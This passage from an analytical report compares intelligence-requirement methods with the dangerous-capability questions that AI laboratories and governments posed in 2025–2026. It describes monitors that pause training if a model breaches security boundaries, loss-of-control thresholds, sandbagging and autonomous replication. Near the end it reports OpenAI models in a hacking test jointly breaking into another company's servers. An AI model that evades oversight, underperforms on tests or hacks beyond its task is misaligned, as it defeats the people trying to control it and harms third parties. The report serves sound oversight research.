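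Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, answered that they had set out to measure distraction, so it was hardly a design flaw. The gorilla only showed whether students had plotted the data, which is a sensible first step with any dataset. They also accused their critics of stretching the word "hypothesis" to cover any thought. In the final reply, *Data bias*, Felin and colleagues accepted that hypotheses can mislead scientists but said the only way to correct a bad hypothesis is to find a better one.

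Much of this dispute is about a definition, but both sides have a point that matters for intelligence. If Felin and colleagues are right, a service that abolished its list would still have an unwritten one, made up of its staff's habits and assumptions. The case of Iraq's calutrons fits that view, since independent experts with no list also overlooked them. Yanai and Lercher's result suggests that a person with a specific question may skip a quick general look at the material. A service could keep its written questions but have staff look through a sample of the raw material before trying to answer them, though neither group tested that combination.

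### Radiologists and lung scans

In a 1999 experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested for it in experts. They asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last set of scans. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the radiologists missed it. More than half of those 20 had looked straight at it, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of such experiments.

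Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, adapted the gorilla experiment to use an abnormality that radiologists need to find. They asked 50 radiologists to mark every lung nodule in a series of scans. The last scan also showed a breast tumour 9.1 centimetres across, and 33 of the 50 (66%) did not report it. Years of experience made no detectable difference.

Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists with a checklist of possible findings, which included a breast mass. Only one of the 30 (3%) missed the mass. The second group had an easier job, since they read two scans instead of seven and did not have to mark every nodule, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The checklist helped because it listed the mass, and it would not have helped radiologists find a disease that nobody had thought to include. The result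 is therefore evidence for using a longer list rather than for searching without one.

Other medical studies show a similar pattern. Hults and colleagues describe one in which specialists read brain scans of 60 patients who had a known kind of lesion. In a routine reading, the specialists missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who were told to look for that kind of lesion missed them in only four or five patients on average.

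In another study, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a head. Those whose display outlined important structures on the picture steered more accurately, but only 1 of the 15 noticed either of two unexpected problems, a loose screw and a displaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who used an ordinary display. A later experiment found that the outlines did not make people notice less, possibly because its participants only watched a video and didn't handle the equipment. In that experiment, people with an extra counting task noticed a stray swab 8% of the time, compared with 47% for people without one. If overload is part of the problem, cutting a list from 60 questions to 20 might help people notice things that neither list covers.

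Focus usually helps people do the task they were given, though it also makes them miss other things. Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2017), in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, point out that people told to watch for the gorilla would presumably have miscounted the basketball passes. A service that gives more attention to the unexpected will probably do its listed work a little worse.

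### Tests of structured analysis

Intelligence agencies' best-known method for keeping analysts open-minded is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from favouring the first explanation they think of. The analyst lists possible explanations across the top of a grid and evidence down the side, marks how well each item fits each explanation, and chooses the one with the least evidence against it. American and British government handbooks recommend the method, although nobody had tested it thoroughly when they adopted it.

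Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, ran one of the larger tests. They randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to learn and use ACH or to work however they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent, Bayes' theorem gives chances of 46%, 31%, 15% and 8% for the four tribes.

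The analysts who used ACH were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, compared with 21 for those who didn't use it and 33 for random answers. The difference between the two groups could be chance, but there is no sign that ACH helped. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. ACH did make the analysts much better at judging which characteristics were useful, but this did not make their final answers more accurate.

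Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, then examined the same analysts' written notes. All 12 characteristics were considered by 23 of the 25 analysts who used ACH and 17 of the 25 who did not. But only 3 of the ACH users took account of the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the others. ACH has no step for such background rates. Its users were more thorough about what was on the form but less likely to use a relevant fact missing from it, which looks a lot like the narrowing that Yanai and Lercher found in students. The analysts averaged only 14 months' experience and had half a day of training in the method, so skilled users might do better.

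Other tests of the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) are no more encouraging. Dhami and colleagues review an earlier study of 24 people in which ACH reduced bias only among those with no experience of analysis. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), people who used ACH to judge a suspect's guilt did not apply it properly, and the comparison group showed no bias that ACH could have reduced.

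Simple arithmetic worked better than ACH. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, which reduced the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts. Part of that benefit is statistical, because averaging random answers produced a comparable improvement. But unlike the random averages, the analysts' averages also ranked the tribes more accurately as the group grew.

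The experiment gave participants all four possible tribes, so it shows how well people choose between explanations they already have. ACH may still help a group that is stuck on one favoured explanation, as Israeli intelligence was in 1973. But neither an ACH grid nor averaging people's judgments can reveal an explanation that nobody has listed.

### From the laboratory to the office

The most obvious difference between a laboratory experiment and an agency is that more people see the evidence in an agency. If five people look independently and each has a 74% chance of missing something, the chance that all five miss it is only 22%. But five people working from the same list are not independent, because the list draws their attention away from the same things. Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers with different goals, which makes their misses more independent. With more people, whoever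 notices something also has to persuade the others, a problem the experiments leave out.

Analysts also have more time than the students, who saw their data only once. An agency may watch the same site for months and get another chance to notice what it missed. But the gorilla is unmistakable once somebody sees it, while real warning signs are usually fainter, and sometimes an adversary is hiding them.

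AI safety teams probably run a similar risk to Yanai and Lercher's students. Software runs many tests of AI models and scores each one. An evaluator who reads only the scores could miss strange behaviour in the transcripts, much as a student who calculated only the correlation missed the picture. Reading some transcripts with no particular question in mind would serve the same purpose as plotting the graph. Another AI model could read far more transcripts, but it would also be following instructions that somebody wrote.

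All this makes it likely that asking first narrows what individuals notice, at least when they are busy and can answer the question without looking around. How much of the effect persists in a large organisation over several months is unknown.

### Devil's advocates and genuine dissenters

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a small review department to argue against its own assessments. The department is nicknamed *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite seems likely". Its staff can question any conclusion and send their papers directly to senior decision makers. The unit did not prevent the surprise attack of October 2023, although Israeli press reports say that a few weeks earlier its head had questioned the belief that Hamas was deterred. That failure alone is not enough to condemn the unit, because nobody has published a count of how often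 it has improved an assessment.

Experiments give devil's advocates some support. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that people generally made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people who really disagreed prompted others to think of more original ideas than people playing the part of a dissenter did. In related work by Nemeth, role-players could even lead people to think of more reasons for their original view. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found that groups deciding a business case looked for more balanced information when their members truly disagreed, and that an appointed devil's advocate helped less.

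A manager can't order people to disagree sincerely, but can recruit people who already do, ask for everyone's opinion in writing before a meeting, and let a minority publish its own conclusion. In the October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons, for example, the State Department's intelligence bureau recorded that it saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau was right, but its dissent had little effect on policy.

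Betts, who thought intelligence failures were inevitable, saw a risk in making dissent someone's permanent job. Officials who know that it is someone's job to object may treat every objection as a ritual, but if they take every objection seriously, they will get more false alarms. Dissent is also a better remedy for disbelief than for a failure to ask the right question, because a dissenter usually disputes the answer to a question that somebody has already asked.

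### Expiry dates for requirements

A requirement with an expiry date lapses unless someone who needs the answer renews it. This could stop lists from growing until they are useless, as the NSA's list had by 2001. It would also force people to recheck old assumptions, such as the one about Egyptian aircraft in 1973.

No one seems to have tested expiry dates on intelligence requirements. The closest evidence, from laws that expire, is mixed. The US Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an end date so that it would have to reconsider them. It then extended them repeatedly, once as part of a stopgap spending bill, before three of them lapsed in 2020. Busy officials could likewise renew intelligence requirements without properly reconsidering them.

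Slow threats are a more serious difficulty. If a country conducts a nuclear test about once in 20 years, a requirement that expires annually will usually come up for renewal after a year without a test. Officials will be tempted to drop it, much as American agencies let their coverage of India decline before its 1974 test. It would be safer to reduce the requirement in uneventful periods to one or two indicators that are cheap to monitor, with a rule that restores it after a specified event, such as an election like India's in 1998.

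### A channel for things that fit no question

Staff who notice something odd need somewhere to report it, even if it answers none of their intelligence requirements. A good model is the confidential system NASA has run since 1976, in which American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses. People who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received well over a million reports and has led to many safety alerts, but it is hard to say how many accidents it has prevented, because flying also became safer for other reasons.

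Hospitals have more experience of the costs of reporting findings nobody asked for. A radiologist who looks for pneumonia and happens to see a nodule is normally expected to report it. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review of research on how doctors read scans, notes that many such findings need no action and that reporting them can cause unnecessary worry and treatment. It adds that radiologists rarely make these discoveries by pure chance, because they have been trained in what else to look for and some have search routines for it.

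Suppose that an agency's staff report 200 oddities a year, that each takes half a day to check, and that two turn out to matter. The checks would take 100 working days, or 50 days per discovery. That is well worth the time if one of the two is a coming attack, but after several months without a discovery, the reviewer will be tempted to stop reading carefully.

A reporting channel also doesn't help if nobody notices the oddity. The students with hypotheses had space on the page for other conclusions, but most had nothing to put there. Reports can also go unanswered, as the FBI agent's July 2001 memo about flight schools did. Requiring a named person to answer every report within, say, ten days would help with that, but would add work.

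### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of developments that nobody is watching for yet. It is meant to produce new questions, so it addresses the problem of unasked questions more directly than any of the other remedies.

Conservation scientists have one of the better records of spotting issues early. In 2009, a group led by William Sutherland of Cambridge University chose 15 emerging environmental issues. The group reviewed the list ten years later and found that some issues, such as microplastic pollution, had become major concerns, while others had developed much less. A scan can find important topics early, but a decision maker reading the list in 2009 could not have told which issues would become major. Reviewing the list also reveals little about the issues that the scanners left out.

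Scanners usually consult experts, who may all have the same blind spot. In the 1980s a panel of uranium enrichment specialists would probably have dismissed calutrons, so a scan needs a few outsiders whose suggestions the specialists cannot vote down. Decision-makers can still ignore a good scan. In 2008 a long-range forecast from the US National Intelligence Council described a possible pandemic of a new respiratory disease and named China among the places where it might begin, but many governments were poorly prepared for Covid-19 eleven years later.

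### Reserving a share of collection

An agency could also exempt some collectors from all requirements so that they look for unlisted dangers full time, instead of hoping to notice them while searching for something else. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much the work on listed dangers would suffer. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the next serious danger is on the agency's list and a 20% chance that it is not. The chance of detecting a danger depends on the share of effort, *s*, that goes to looking for its kind:

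chance of detection = 1 − e^(−3*s*)

Effort has diminishing returns in this formula. Half of the agency's effort detects 78% of the dangers it is aimed at, and all of it detects 95%. If the agency puts all its effort into the listed dangers, it detects 95% of them and none of the others, or 76% of all dangers. If it reserves 20% of its effort for open search, it detects 91% of the listed dangers and 45% of the unlisted ones, or about 82% of all dangers.

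That generously assumes an hour of open search is as productive as an hour spent on the list. The table shows what happens to the 20% reserve if open search is only a fraction as productive.

| Effectiveness of open search, compared with listed search | Unlisted dangers detected | All dangers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 45% | 82% |
| Half | 26% | 78% |
| Three-tenths | 16% | 76% |
| One-tenth | 6% | 74% |
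| No reserve | 0% | 76% |

If open search is only a tenth as effective as listed search, the reserve reduces detection from 76% to 74%. Detection is the same with or without the reserve when open search is about three-tenths as effective. The result also depends on how complete the list is. If unlisted dangers made up only 5% of the total, a 20% reserve would lower detection from 90% to 89% even if open search were as effective as listed search.

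The case for a reserve therefore depends largely on how productive open search is, which the medical studies let us estimate roughly. In the brain scan study, a routine reading found the lesions in 65% of patients and a targeted one in about 92%. Under the same formula, the routine reading was about four-tenths as effective, which would justify the reserve. In the study by Williams and colleagues, radiologists who were counting nodules found the breast tumour 34% of the time, against 97% for those with the checklist. That makes the nodule counters about an eighth as effective, which would be too low to justify the reserve. The brain scan figure is the better guide to a dedicated reserve because those doctors were looking for anything abnormal, while the nodule counters had a different task. But both groups knew what a tumour or a lesion looks like, so people searching for an entirely new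 danger would probably do worse.

Tax authorities have a similar problem. The US Internal Revenue Service chooses most of its audits by looking for suspicious returns, but it also audits a random sample. Random audits recover less money per case and honest taxpayers dislike them, but they show the agency what its selection rules miss, so it can improve the rules. Open search could likewise prove worthwhile by adding good questions to the list, a benefit the formula leaves out.

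Managers tend to divert a reserve to other work when a crisis comes. Low-ranked subjects stayed thinly staffed even under the American policy of "global coverage". To test the idea, an agency could protect a small reserve for a year or two, plant some unlisted problems in its material, and count how many the searchers find. With the numbers above, a 5% reserve would lower the detection rate by less than half a percentage point even if open search were only a tenth as effective.

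## What do governments and AI laboratories already ask about dangerous capabilities?

An agency must know which dangers are on its list before it can decide how much effort to reserve for unlisted ones. AI has no single list, because each large developer writes its own and several governments have added others. By late 2026 most of these lists covered biological weapons and cyberattack, but they overlapped much less on other dangers.

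An intelligence requirement must do more than name a danger. As in the border example, it needs a decision that somebody must make and a date by which to make it. It also needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough and an owner who must act when that evidence arrives. Few of the public questions about AI have all four.

### Anthropic

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the safety framework of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The version that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these two if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist. Anthropic has in mind a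 team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and compares what the team could do with the model to what it could do with only the AI of 2023.

Another threshold covers AI systems with so much trust and access that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The last covers AI that automates research or dramatically speeds it up. Anthropic is concerned about fields including weapons development, energy and robotics, but for now it tests only for automated AI research.

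Anthropic treats the research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also treats the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the work, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Because gains compound, two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain rather than an 18-fold one.

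On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of the filing. Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall pace. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure.

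METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already reviewed Anthropic's private figures for the summer and calculated that progress was 1.97 times as fast as normal. In Anthropic's illustration, that pace would produce a 76-fold gain in a year. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

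A warning system can reasonably take forecasts into account, because test scores show a faster pace only after the research has happened. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had once noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecasts, because it has redacted them from its public reports.

Anthropic's thresholds also come with few indicators. The company writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one. It plans to weigh the evidence and make a case for its conclusion. This approach lets the company drop tests that have become too easy for models, but also lets it decide what counts as crossing a threshold after seeing the results.

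Once the research threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from its own staff and models. It also plans to do ambitious security research and study its models' behavior more closely. It plans to write risk reports and have at least one outside reviewer examine them, but none of these measures requires it to stop work.

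Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development. That argument may be right, but the change weakens the link between asking whether a model has reached a capability level and making a decision based on the answer.

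Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation, when it has or is about to have a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. To keep that promise, it has to know how far its competitors have got, but no one is assigned to collect that information, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack it.

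The policy assigns the final decision to the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same danger anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve the decision. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it decides that a model in internal use poses much greater risks than earlier ones, it gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis.

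Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the company's goal of finding ways around its own weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company finished on 6 October 2026.

The thresholds keep changing, which makes it hard to compare one year's answers with the next. Anthropic's July policy is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth of 2026. The company clarified the research threshold in April and revised the one for new weapons in May (Anthropic, 2026). Some of these changes serve the purpose of an expiry date, because the company is rechecking its old questions. In February it also admitted that determining that a model had not reached an earlier version of the research threshold had become more subjective than it would like.

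The same record states that Anthropic may pause in any circumstances it chooses. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

The policy has no threshold for cyberattack, but Anthropic covers cyberattack in a separate framework written to comply with a California law.

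### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last overhauled in April 2025, ties its thresholds more closely to decisions. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

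A second group of questions has no such thresholds. The Decoder lists autonomous replication, where a model copies itself and keeps running without permission, and sandbagging, where it deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI calls these research categories because it does not yet understand the dangers well or know how to test for them. A separate category is reasonable for questions that are not yet fully defined, as long as someone eventually defines them.

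A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattack, for example, if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended real systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not know about. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

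OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed the threshold. The company therefore took these precautions 25 days earlier than if it had waited for confirmation.

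OpenAI also slowed other training that August, partly because of a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The same document contains the question about AI closest to the brigade commander's. While a model is training or taking tests with tools, detectors monitor its internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. If these find that the model has probably breached a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Unless the teams show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

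This rule specifies a decision, a threshold, owners and a deadline, and the work stops if nobody can settle the matter. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

In November OpenAI went further. It now trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*). OpenAI also said it could halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. But these rules respond to what a model does, and a model can become dangerous without doing anything the monitors would detect.

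It is less clear who looks after the longer-term questions. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained. The framework is also due to change, since OpenAI said in August that it needed a broader approach.

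OpenAI also decided to stop testing specifically how persuasive its models are, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), although recent models had already reached "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict political uses and watch for violations after release. This monitoring can catch a campaign that breaks the rules, but it gives little warning that a new model is much more persuasive than the last.

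Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's response to a threshold, like Anthropic's, can therefore depend on information about other companies.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind asks whether its models could be used for harmful manipulation, a question that OpenAI dropped. The third version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has critical capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, AI research and harmful manipulation. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm.

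If a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For the AI research levels, the company also wants a review before large-scale use inside Google, because an AI that speeds up research could do harm without being released.

The framework also includes an exploratory approach to loss of control, which Google DeepMind presents as unfinished work. The approach is to look for signs that a model could reason its way around human oversight, which would make it unsafe to rely only on reading the model's reasoning.

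OpenAI and Google DeepMind can both defend their choices about manipulation. Testers can count the software flaws a model finds, but a laboratory study of persuasion is weak evidence of what would happen over months of conversations with millions of people. A threshold that nobody can measure gives little warning. But dropping the question removes the main reason to develop a better test.

### Washington's question about hacking

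The most concrete question the US government has asked in public is how well an AI model can hack. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the agency that protects civilian government networks) lead the work and must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others.

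The order also provides for a voluntary arrangement with AI companies. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Since "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, a company could offer two days or none. The public may get the model later than the trusted partners, which would give the government longer to study it before general release.

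So someone is responsible for answering the question, and there is a threshold, although the testing that sets it is classified. It is less clear what decision the answer informs. If the NSA finds that a model is dangerously good at hacking, the main result is that defenders may get early access to it. Officials can help choose the trusted partners, and CISA is to make it easier for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use covered models where appropriate. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval process for new models.

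That decision is useful against cyberattacks, because defenders with a head start can find and repair flaws before attackers learn to exploit them. A head start helps less against some other dangers. A water company might fix its software in 30 days, but no government could develop a vaccine and protect its population in that time.

This may be one reason why the order has no comparable process for biology or loss of control, though the order gives no reason for omitting them. A government that learned a model could help make a biological weapon might still want to tighten controls on the sale of synthetic DNA or ask the company to wait.

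### The national security memorandum and the standards centre

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on the armed forces' and intelligence agencies' own use of AI. According to the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure that the systems they field are robust, steerable and controllable. It also bars companies from disabling or modifying, without prior approval, any system that troops depend on.

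In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, a former NSA official, calls the memo's standard precise. It requires a system to work reliably, keep working in unexpected conditions, follow the commander's intent, and remain controllable if it drifts. He thinks this means in practice that agencies test a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, and cut it off if it goes wrong. Horowitz, a former defence official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change in the same piece. His main doubt is whether people will trust the White House to carry the memo out.

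This could become a good requirement for a system in military use, with a commander responsible for deciding whether to switch the system off. But it concerns products that the government buys, so a commander could know that a targeting system is controllable without knowing whether a laboratory's unreleased model could escape its controls.

The memorandum also moves responsibility for testing. Under President Biden, companies that volunteered their models for testing dealt mainly with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. According to Nguyen, the new approach brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of each contract.

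NIST still has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. The center therefore asks about biology, which the June order does not cover. But it depends on voluntary agreements with companies and has no public threshold at which anyone must act. NIST is also only one of the bodies that officials consult under the June order.

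### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 the administration broadened its questions about AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the launch of the Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI.

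At its first meeting, the White House's AI task force agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. Gold (2026) writes in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last phrase could refer to AI systems escaping human control, or to which company is legally responsible when something goes wrong. Scientists would collect quite different evidence for each, so the task force would help them by saying which it means.

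The Super Intelligence Force has leaders and a deadline but has published no thresholds. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. One of its leaders is also to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about hacks and other problems.

The administration wants the industry to lead on safety standards. In CFR's *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen warns that nobody will trust the six companies that signed a White House accord in September if they alone decide what to measure. He expects them to choose to measure automated AI research, cyber and weapons capabilities, and how controllable their models are, which is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI already ask about.

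He thinks national security officials would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and that civil society groups would ask about leaks of personal information. He proposes that a national laboratory or similar institution tell the companies what the security agencies want measured. This would be a small version of the process American departments use to propose intelligence priorities.

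As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton is responsible for the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, so he could add the danger of a rival's unreleased AI models to it, or rank that danger higher if it is listed. He may already have done so, but the ranking is secret.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress sometimes tries to influence the ranking. Section 607 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) calls for the director to treat "hostile foreign cyber actors" as a national intelligence priority. The term covers groups such as foreign scam centres, which, according to the bill, stole at least $7.6 billion from Americans in 2025. The section names eight organisations and calls for a report within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

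The section is a "sense of Congress", an opinion that does not bind the director. Still, it shows that senators will ask for a subject to be included in the framework when they care enough about it, and they did not ask for AI capabilities to be included there. The bill has a separate part on AI, which covers subjects such as how the agencies use AI to choose targets, the export of AI technology, and how hostile AI systems might interact with the agencies' own. The Senate Intelligence Committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 20 May 2026, and both chambers would have to pass it before it became law.

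*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), a proposed House addition to that year's defence bill, comes much closer to an intelligence requirement. It would have the Pentagon define tiers of artificial general intelligence, by which Harrigan means AI that matches or exceeds human experts in a wide range of fields. The tiers would "inform intelligence collection requirements" and cover weapons, cyberattack, autonomy, strategic deception, military research, and research that produces more powerful AI.

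An amendment that one member proposed in June would, if it became law, create a group of analysts to continuously monitor AI progress in China and other rival countries and write a classified assessment at least once a year. An annual report would probably be too slow if AI kept improving at its 2026 pace, but the amendment links a level of AI capability to what intelligence collectors should look for.

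### The European and British lists

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it must assess four "systemic risks" from their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed, so OpenAI still has to consider manipulation in Europe, and Anthropic has to consider both manipulation and cyberattack.

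The code leaves the thresholds largely to the companies. Each one defines tiers of risk, explains which it would accept, and uses them to decide whether to sell a model. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. An early warning system needs such forecasts, and officials could later compare them with what happened. But a company that sets its tiers high will seem to have plenty of time before it exceeds them.

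The UK AI Security Institute's May 2025 research agenda covers more subjects than the EU's four, including cyber misuse, chemistry and biology, crime, autonomous systems, how AI influences people, and how well society could withstand AI's effects. The institute also studies safeguards and ways to keep AI systems under control. Because it is a research body and not a regulator, its questions have no threshold at which a company must stop. This makes them weaker as requirements, but it lets the institute study a danger before anyone knows what the threshold should be.

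### Who asks about what

The table compares the public lists. "Threshold" means the body has set a level at which it says something should happen, and "listed" means it asks about the danger without setting a level of its own. A dash means only that the danger has no separate entry. The American government almost certainly has classified questions about foreign AI, and other governments probably do too, but outsiders cannot see them.

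| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | June 2026 order | Super Intelligence Force | EU code | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | – | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattack | In a separate framework | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold from classified tests | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | – | – | Part of loss of control | Part of autonomous systems |
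| Loss of control | Threshold | Research only | Exploratory | – | Possibly | Listed | Listed |
| Harmful manipulation | – | Dropped in 2025 | Threshold | – | – | Listed | Listed |
| Automated research on weapons, energy or robotics | Named but not yet tested | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Large groups of AI agents acting together | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The agreement in the top rows is weaker evidence than it looks because the lists are not independent. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. If the companies overlooked something when they wrote the first lists in 2023, governments that built on those lists may have overlooked it too.

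Anthropic says it tests only AI research, and not research on weapons or energy, because its models are probably strongest at AI research and progress there is easier to assess. For a similar reason, Colby favoured subjects that already had collectors. Anthropic also argues that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers, so AI research is a sensible place to start. But a model could become very good at designing weapons before it transforms AI research, and no company on this list has said what it would do then.

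The last row is empty partly because nearly every threshold describes what one model can do. If a thousand copies of a model divided up a cyberattack, or agents from several companies worked together, each could stay below its developer's threshold while the group did something that no single agent could. The EU code and the British agenda are broad enough to cover such groups, but neither lists them as a separate danger.

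## Which AI surprises of 2025 and 2026 did those questions catch or miss?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test worked together to break into another company's servers. No published threshold covered groups of AI agents. But OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May, so that gap explains only part of what went wrong. The table compares the public lists with this surprise and four others.

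| Surprise | What public documents had asked | Who noticed first | How long it took | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 | Mostly about threats to American AI, less about the quality of Chinese models | Specialists who followed public releases | Two months from the preview to general alarm | Not heeding public information |
| Hacking ability, 2026 | A named danger with thresholds | The developers | OpenAI took precautions 25 days before it was sure | None so far |
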